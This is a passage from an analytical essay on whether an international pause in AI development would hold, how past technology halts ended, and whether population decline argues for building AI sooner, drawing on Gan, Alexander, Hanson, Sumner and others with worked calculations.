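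Gan next asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and the result is an open race. If m is the average number of discoveries a month and w is the number of months available to respond, cheating doesn't pay when

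m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

At the start, this requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. As w shrinks, m has to rise, but a country will not pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In this example, that limits m to about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up secretly | Monitoring needed (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
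|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the monitoring cost raises the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If restarting takes two months, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, the limit rises to 25.5 months. More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

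Gan chose the values of cooperation and racing for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Even within the 18.9 months, both countries might race if each expected the other to. The results also depend on how dangerous a race is. With the 75 percent risk of catastrophe that Gan uses elsewhere for development at full speed, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

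Gan also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking its rival during the pause. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first. If only that final stage mattered, the follower would have less to gain by cheating.

Gan's example suggests that an international pause may be more likely to collapse early than to last too long, but this depends on whether computing power keeps growing. If it does, developers who restart after two years have 16 times as much and could recover much of the lost time. If investment collapses instead, as wolajacy expects, cheating takes longer and the agreement can last longer, but restarting is also harder. Similarly, cheap monitoring makes a pause more effective but also easier to prolong.

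### Four earlier halts

Halts in recombinant DNA research, nuclear power, supersonic flight and human embryo editing have turned out very differently. These four cases can't show how often halts last too long, but they suggest what makes people restart.

In July 1974, scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience. By 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made by genetically engineered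 bacteria.

This halt ended quickly partly because the scientists who called for it wanted to do the research themselves and had arranged a meeting to decide what to do next. The case resembles a voluntary pause by AI researchers, but the experiments were small and the commercial stakes were still low. Scientists could also start with the safer experiments and learn from them, which would be harder with AI if a single failure could be catastrophic.

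American nuclear power took much longer to recover. Orders for new reactors were already collapsing before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences after the accident and resumed in 1980, but the orders did not return. The commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The first reactor from the 2012 approvals, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023, about seven years late and far over budget.

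This case partly supports wolajacy's argument, because the official pause lasted about a year but investment took decades to recover. However, the pause was not the main cause, and utilities could burn coal and gas instead. Existing reactors kept running, and other countries kept building new ones. American companies that stopped building frontier AI might also lose skills and investors, but the technology could still advance elsewhere.

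Nuclear power also shows that a pause can last for decades when it has a condition instead of an end date. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Half a century later, the United States still has no permanent repository for that waste. Wisconsin adopted a similar rule in 1983 and repealed it in 2016 without waiting for a repository. A pause that lasts until AI is safe could also go on for decades if researchers can't meet that condition or governments can't agree on whether they have.

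In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The ban closed off many of the routes that might have supported a larger supersonic industry. Concorde flew across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner is in service today. In June 2025, 52 years after the ban began, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

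The ban had no end date, and it left few companies with a reason to campaign against it. The same could happen with AI if a pause bankrupted the companies that wanted to restart. But supersonic airliners also burned a lot of fuel, and most travellers were content with slower, cheaper flights. A country lost much less by giving them up than it might by giving up advanced AI.

Restrictions on editing human embryos come closest to a worldwide halt. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad public agreement. That same month, Congress added a clause to a one-year spending law that prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials, and it has kept renewing the clause. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the international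 norm, announcing in 2018 that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2019 a group of scientists proposed a global moratorium of perhaps five years on using edited embryos to make babies. In 2025 several cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium. So an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a pause will end, because renewing it may be easier than reopening the argument. But laboratory research continued, and many couples can already avoid passing on inherited diseases by screening embryos. Companies and governments have much more to gain from AI, so they would have stronger reasons both to cheat on a ban and to lift it.

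The longest of these halts lasted about half a century. That is long enough to deprive most of today's adults of a technology, but it is poor evidence that a halt could last forever. The halts lasted longest where people had good substitutes and a country lost little by falling behind, and neither is likely to be true of advanced AI.

### Would an older, smaller society restart?

If an AI pause began in 2027, the world's population would peak almost sixty years later in the UN's central projection and about thirty years later in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast. For at least a generation, therefore, population decline could do little to keep the whole world from restarting AI development.

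Population decline could matter sooner in the countries that make advanced chips. South Korea recorded about 715,000 births in 1995 but 230,000 in 2023. Without migration, it will have less than a third as many 30-year-olds in 2053 as it had in 2025, and its chip companies will have far fewer young engineers to hire. Even there, the shortage would barely matter for a pause of one or two years.

An idle industry can lose skills much faster than a country loses people. If the industry hired nobody and 7 percent of its experts left each year, half would be gone in ten years. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to halve. AI developers would still have their code, research papers and models, which could help train new engineers. Chip factories depend more on practical experience, so they might be harder to restart.

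It is less clear whether an older society would want to restart AI development. Older people have less time to wait for better medicine, but Bostrom notes that a grandparent might prefer a slower timetable for a grandchild's sake. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries adopted more robots, which suggests that labour shortages can make a society keener on automation. This may not hold for AI, because factory robots did not raise fears of human extinction.

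Japan's return to nuclear power is a closer test. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and had none running from September 2013 until August 2015. It then began to restart them, even though its population was shrinking and more than a quarter of its people were over 65. By the end of 2025, it had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the accident. This shows that an ageing society can return to a technology that frightens many of its people, but Japan had a strong reason to because it imports most of its fuel. It also had reactors ready to use, whereas a country that restarted frontier AI after several decades might have to rebuild much of the industry.

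A simple calculation shows when population decline could start to matter. Suppose that after a pause was due to end, people restart AI development at an average rate of either 5 or 2 percent a year, and that in a shrinking society this rate falls by 1 percent each year, in line with the population.

| Starting rate and population | Still paused after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Never restarts |
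|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, constant population | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5%, shrinking population | 62% | 14% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 2%, constant population | 82% | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| 2%, shrinking population | 83% | 46% | 28% | 14% |

Population decline adds only about one percentage point to the chance that the pause is still in force ten years after its planned end. After a century, it doubles that chance in the slower case and raises it about sixfold in the faster one. These figures assume that a smaller population makes restarting less likely, but the opposite could be true if worker shortages made people want AI more. The figures for never restarting also assume that the population keeps shrinking towards zero, which would be a bigger problem for humanity than the pause.

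## Does population decline call for AI soon, or only eventually?

A shrinking society loses more than a stable one if it never builds AI, so population decline is a reason to build AI eventually. The few writers who have discussed population decline and AI together disagree about whether decline is also a reason to hurry. One of those most pessimistic about a future without AI would still accept a pause.

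### A grim century and a short pause

In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 summary of the debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. But if humanity never gets AI, he thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that within 100 years people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He thought the most likely cause was a weapon made with synthetic biology. If that didn't happen, he expected stagnation, authoritarian politics, collapsing fertility and a slow fall in inherited intelligence to make the world poorer and its institutions worse.

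Alexander denied that he had to support speeding AI up just because 50% is more than 20%. He thought that "short, carefully-tailored pauses" could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of collapse. He was willing to consider a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, or one that lasts until regulators are ready.

These views are consistent because the 50 percent covers a whole century. A two-year pause adds two years of that risk, while the 20 percent comes with AI itself, and a good pause could reduce it. Suppose that AI could arrive today, and that collapse is as bad as extinction. If the risk without AI is the same every year, a delay of D years is worthwhile when it lowers AI's risk from 20 percent to a level p such that

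0.5^(D ÷ 100) × (1 − p) > 0.8

The table shows how many percentage points the delay has to cut from AI's risk. The last column assumes instead that the yearly risk starts at zero and rises steadily, with the total risk still reaching 50 percent after a century. That is closer to Alexander's view, since he expected the slower problems to take a few generations to become a crisis.

| Length of delay | Reduction needed, constant risk without AI | Reduction needed, rising risk without AI |
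|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 points | Less than 0.01 points |
| 2 years | 1.1 points | 0.02 points |
| 5 years | 2.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 20 years | 11.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 30 years | 18.5 points | 5.1 points |

If the risk is constant, a delay of more than 32 years loses more than even a perfectly safe AI would gain. That limit is probably too strict, because a country in Venezuela's condition still has people and can recover. Alexander's more recent figures, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), also loosen it. He keeps a 20 percent chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently restricts humanity's future, such as a regime with abhorrent values. The combined risk is 44 percent, and if a delay could remove all of it, the limit would rise from 32 years to 84.

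The 50 percent figure is the weakest here. Alexander linked several sources for the forecast of collapse, but a reader who checked them objected that none showed progress reversing. One was about progress slowing down. Another was about "cost disease", the tendency of services such as education to become more expensive as other industries become more productive. This has accompanied two centuries of growth. Others discussed political intolerance or the theory of government without arguing that collapse was likely. The source on fertility and intelligence was Alexander's own essay, which mostly argued that people worry about them too much.

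The objection is a good one, but it doesn't address the risk of engineered weapons, which Alexander thought was the largest. That risk has little to do with birth rates. Someone who accepts the objection can still fear a century without AI, though not mainly because of a shrinking population.

The essay in question, *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, dates from August 2022. Alexander calls the idea that low birth rates could drive humanity extinct "100% false". He expected the world's population to keep growing for the rest of the century, and thought that countries with little immigration would shrink, but mostly slowly. He pointed out that even with 800 million people in 2100, China would have far more than the 500 million or so who frightened Europeans and Americans in the early 1900s. (The UN has since cut its projection for 2100 to 633 million.)

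Alexander estimated that the number of researchers has to grow about tenfold each century to keep science moving at the same speed. If that number stopped growing, science would slow to a tenth of its present speed by 2100. A population 30 percent smaller would lower the speed to 7 percent of today's, a difference he found hard to worry about. As in Jones's model, most of the slowdown comes from the number of researchers no longer growing rather than from population decline.

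Alexander's main argument was that "2100 is not a real year", because by then powerful AI or genetic engineering for intelligence would probably have changed society so much that population forecasts would no longer matter. He gave only a 5 to 10 percent chance that the world would reach 2100 without either technology. In the two essays together, fertility collapse is part of a grim future that Alexander thinks is unlikely. If a world with neither technology had a 50 percent chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster by this route would be about 2.5 to 5 percent.

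### Hanson's deadline

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is much more worried about falling fertility. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, his default forecast is that in about 40 years the economy will start to decline and innovation will pause, and that both will last several centuries. The population eventually recovers because insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, keep growing while everyone else shrinks in number. These groups lose little by resisting new technology, since hardly any is appearing. Alexander extrapolated the same trend in 2022 and found that the two groups would make up most of the American population by 2250, but he presented this as an amusing result of assuming that nothing else changes. Hanson takes it seriously, and treats human-level AI before the decline as one of a few "off chances" of escape.

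In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson thinks that the world finds new ideas at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy. The economy needs people, and he expects the population to peak in about thirty years, close to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's date and about thirty years before the UN's. When the economy shrinks, innovation falls with it and doesn't pick up again until well after fertility has recovered.

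To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every D years until the peak and then halves every H years for ever. An economy that shrinks this way produces only a finite amount, even over an infinite future. Measured in years of output at the peak, the total is H ÷ ln 2. An economy that kept growing would produce D × (2^(T ÷ D) − 1) ÷ ln 2 in T years. Setting the two equal gives the number of years of ordinary growth that would produce as much innovation as the entire decline:

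T = D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D)

Since 1980 the world economy has doubled about every 24 years. If fertility settles at 1.48, the population will halve every 60 years after its peak, and people will produce about 43 years' worth of innovation at the recent pace during the decline. Including the thirty years before the peak, the total is 73 years' worth. It is 58 years' worth if fertility settles at 1.05, and 92 if it settles at 1.68. Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build human-level AI within this limit, and that slowing AI on purpose would make it harder.

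Hanson's limit is an amount of innovation, not a calendar date, so the effect of a pause depends on how much innovation AI still needs. The next table uses the middle case and assumes that a pause starts now and stops all progress towards AI while the economy keeps growing. This exaggerates the harm, because chips and other useful technologies would keep improving.

| Innovation still needed for human-level AI | Arrival without a pause | After a 2-year pause | After a 20-year pause |
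|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years' worth | 10 years from now | 12 years | 30 years |
| 30 years' worth | 30 years | 32 years | 63 years |
| 50 years' worth | 63 years | 68 years | 208 years |
| 70 years' worth | 208 years | 286 years | Never |
| 72 years' worth | 286 years | Never | Never |

A two-year pause delays AI by two years if AI is close, but by almost eighty years if AI needs 70 years' worth of innovation, because the last steps would then have to come from a tiny economy. So population decline is a strong reason to hurry only if you think AI is very hard to build. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Alexander now gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75 percent chance by 2045. These forecasts belong near the top of the table, where a two-year pause delays AI by about two years.

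Hanson may have moved in the same direction. In *this time is always different*, a more recent essay against pausing AI, Hanson calls AIs "our descendants" and says they already inherit human values from their training texts. One reader took this as a change of mind, since Hanson had previously thought such AI was decades if not centuries away. Hanson replied that the essay didn't discuss timescales. It doesn't mention falling population either, so Hanson's current case against a pause doesn't seem to depend on the deadline.

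The link between economic size and innovation is also open to doubt. Alexander notes that the world of 1820 to 1920 invented the railway, the car, the aeroplane and radio with 10 to 20 percent of today's population. He credits about half of that century's inventions to Britain, whose population then was about 0.3 percent of today's world population. Alexander accepts that those inventors may have had easier discoveries to make, but output per researcher has still varied a great deal. One of Hanson's readers suspected that innovation mostly drives population growth rather than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more ideas with far fewer people.

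Another reader questioned whether slower progress is bad when it comes from a smaller population. If half as many people take twice as long to make the same discoveries, the total number of years people live at each level of technology is the same. The objection works only if humanity has unlimited time. If a disaster will end civilization on a fixed date, the slower world ends before reaching its best years, as in Ord's example of the five centuries.

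### Can anyone forecast fertility past the arrival of AI?

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner says he has no great understanding of fertility or AI, but he sees a problem in combining them, because rapid AI progress may create an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can forecast any social trend, including births. He considers three possibilities: AI progress might slow dramatically, AI might stay at human level but run billions of robots that do almost every job, or superintelligence might take the world in a direction he cannot imagine.

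Even the middle possibility makes fertility unpredictable. People who no longer work and have endless entertainment might have even fewer children. Or they might have more, since cheap help with childcare could make parenthood much more enjoyable, and large families could give them the purpose they used to find in jobs.

Population forecasters had trouble even without AI. Sumner grew up with predictions of a population explosion that proved wrong. He cites China's one-child policy as another surprise, remarking that someone who saw only the graph of births might guess the policy was meant to encourage them. Births had been falling sharply before the policy began in 1980, then rose and did not return to their 1980 level until 1993. When the government relaxed the policy, births increased for two years and then dropped steeply.

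This makes it hard to use a forecast for 2100 as a reason to hurry. The forecast is most reliable if AI progress stalls, but in that case hurrying might not produce the AI needed. If AI does succeed, the forecast is no longer a guide to what would have happened later. A short pause changes little in either case, because it only extends the predictable period by a few years.

Some things beyond Sumner's horizon can still be predicted. People who will be 30 in 2056 are being born this year, so later changes in birth rates can't add to their number, though lower death rates could leave more of them alive. Immigration can move them between countries, but the world's supply of young workers for the next generation is already mostly known. Sumner also warns governments not to run their finances as if they expected to win the lottery. A country that neglected pensions or childcare because AI might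 solve the problem would be making that mistake.

### What else haste requires

A slow population decline is a reason to build AI eventually. Anyone who wants to hurry also has to explain why the next few years matter more than later ones. The decline will take generations, so AI could arrive several decades later and still overlap with most of it. The timing is therefore less remarkable than the writer James Pethokoukis suggests when he calls it "an amazing coincidence" that smart machines are arriving just as humanity begins to shrink.

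One reason to build AI soon would be that a shrinking society might eventually become unable to build it. Hanson's earlier essays come closest to making this argument. The best evidence for it would be signs that AI needs many more decades of work and that the industries behind it are losing people they can't replace. For example, forecasts of AI's arrival might slip towards the second half of the century while chip factories stood idle for lack of engineers. At present, most forecasts are moving earlier.

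Nobody can rule out that AI will prove much harder than it looks, so the window deserves some weight. Suppose Alexander's 25 percent chance that AI arrives after 2045 is spread evenly over the next hundred years' worth of innovation, and Hanson's limit falls somewhere in that range. A two-year pause would then push AI past the limit in about 0.5 percent of cases, and a twenty-year pause in about 5 percent. The 0.5 percent risk matters, but a two-year pause that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would more than make up for it.

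In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill worries that falling populations and harder discoveries could leave civilization stuck at a level of technology where people can make terrible weapons but can't yet defend themselves against them. Machines that do research are one possible way out. In this argument, the danger is mainly that stagnation lasts for centuries, with some risk of disaster every year. A short pause in AI development would add only a year or two of that risk.

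Geruso and Spears argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that humanity should try to stabilize its numbers, and that the search for ways to do it should begin now because nobody has found one. Spears said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that by 1980 one in five people already lived in a country with a birth rate below two, while public debate was still about overpopulation. It makes sense to begin early on a problem that takes decades to notice and decades to fix. But those timescales give little reason to object to a one-year delay in AI, which is only one possible remedy, especially since Geruso and Spears have argued that nobody should be confident that robots will raise birth rates.

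Someone might instead argue that the harm has already begun. In *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came*, subtitled "We had to roll the dice one more time", Smith (2026) describes visiting a Tokyo neighbourhood once known for its youth culture and finding it full of grey-haired people. In the 1990s Japan had four or five people of working age for every person over 65, and by 2023 it had two. It also had seven million fewer people in their twenties than at the peak.

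Ageing on this scale is certainly harmful, but it doesn't follow that a short delay in AI would be. Much of the loss Smith describes is the absence of young people themselves, and AI built next year couldn't increase the number of 20-year-olds before the late 2040s, because they would have to be born first. Machines could do some of the work those people would have done. The case for haste would then depend on showing that Japan has jobs that today's AI can't do, that the next systems could do, and that employers would hand over within a year or so of getting them. If those systems couldn't be used for five years because they lacked approval or robot bodies, a government could gain more by shortening that wait than by avoiding a short delay in AI development. Alexander allows for long waits of this kind, giving only a 25 percent chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within three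 years of being able to do nearly all of it.

Not everyone accepts that the harm is serious, even over the long run. John Q (2025), in *Are pro-natalists living on the same planet ?*, denies that any plausible assumption about fertility leads to a rapid fall in population with many bad consequences, and cites the UN's projections. Those projections do show a slow decline for the world as a whole this century, but they show faster declines in South Korea and China.

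The remaining possibility is that the delay never ends. Hanson argues this too, and it is the most important argument in the essay against pausing. Opponents of earlier technologies, Hanson writes, have "typically just blocked change indefinitely", and outside forces have had to undo the blocks. Hanson knows of no committee that had the power to block a change until it seemed good and then allowed it. Enforcing a global pause would also require frighteningly large powers, and people would learn little in the meantime because most knowledge of AI comes from using it.

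When a reader asked for an example, Hanson named nuclear energy. Other readers replied that hundreds of reactors are running, and Hanson answered that the potential was vastly larger. That makes nuclear power a technology held far below its potential, which is a serious loss but not a permanent ban. Another objection was that regions which blocked a technology could see from their neighbours what they were missing. A worldwide pause would remove that comparison. That difference weakens Hanson's evidence about how badly blocking turns out, but it may strengthen the fear that nobody would notice the loss and demand a restart. Learning could continue during most of the proposed pauses, because existing models would stay in use.

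A delay could become endless even without falling birth rates, although they would make it worse. On Alexander's figures, a pause with a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent has to cut AI's risk by about 1.6 more percentage points to be worthwhile. A treaty with no procedure for lifting the pause would support Hanson's premise that a delay could become endless, and so would an agency whose officials are blamed for accidents but not for missed cures. Barnett raised the same worry in an essay for the 2023 debate, which Alexander summarized. A ban lasting decades seemed unlikely to Alexander when he thought through the details, but he couldn't dismiss it because California had succeeded in almost banning new housing.

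### Moratoriums of several decades

Supporters of a long moratorium can't argue that the delay is too short to matter. If ageing countries need machines that don't yet exist, twenty years of shortages will be far worse than two. And in Hanson's model, an AI that needed 50 years' worth of innovation can take two centuries to develop if there is a twenty-year pause.

Supporters of an AI moratorium can still argue, at least for a while, that the world's population has not started to fall. A twenty-year moratorium starting in 2027 would end before the population peaked even on Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast, and a fifty-year one would end before the peak only if the UN is right. But the research workforce may stop growing, and progress may slow, well before either forecast peak.

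In 2023, Alexander used an online tool for forecasting AI, which gave a date of 2040 for the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction. Even when he changed the settings to drastically cut AI developers' computing power, he could not push the date past 2070. He expected better chips and algorithms to make any ban unenforceable eventually. That makes a permanent loss less likely, but it also means that a long moratorium could fail before anyone has made AI safe.

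Alexander's position has changed in a way that makes his 50 percent harder to defend. In 2023 he defended short pauses, but by 2026 he was describing a global pause that he hoped would last decades. On his earlier figures, if the risk from other causes is constant, a thirty-year delay would have to lower AI's risk from 20 percent to 1.5 percent to break even. He can reconcile the two positions if something else reduces those other risks during the pause. He suggests using the pause partly for research on raising human intelligence, and in 2023 he named genetic enhancement as the only technology besides AI he knew of that could rescue a stagnating world. He also thought genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban than AI. A moratorium that blocked both would leave stagnation unsolved.

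Supporters of other long moratoriums would also have to explain who will do the research and care work in the 2040s and 2050s, and how much of it existing AI can take on. Hendrycks's exemption for narrow systems such as AlphaFold would help with the research. Opening scientific careers to more women, and to more people in China and India, could for decades make up for the researchers lost to population decline. It would do less for nursing homes in South Korea, which will run short of care workers long before a twenty- or thirty-year treaty expires.
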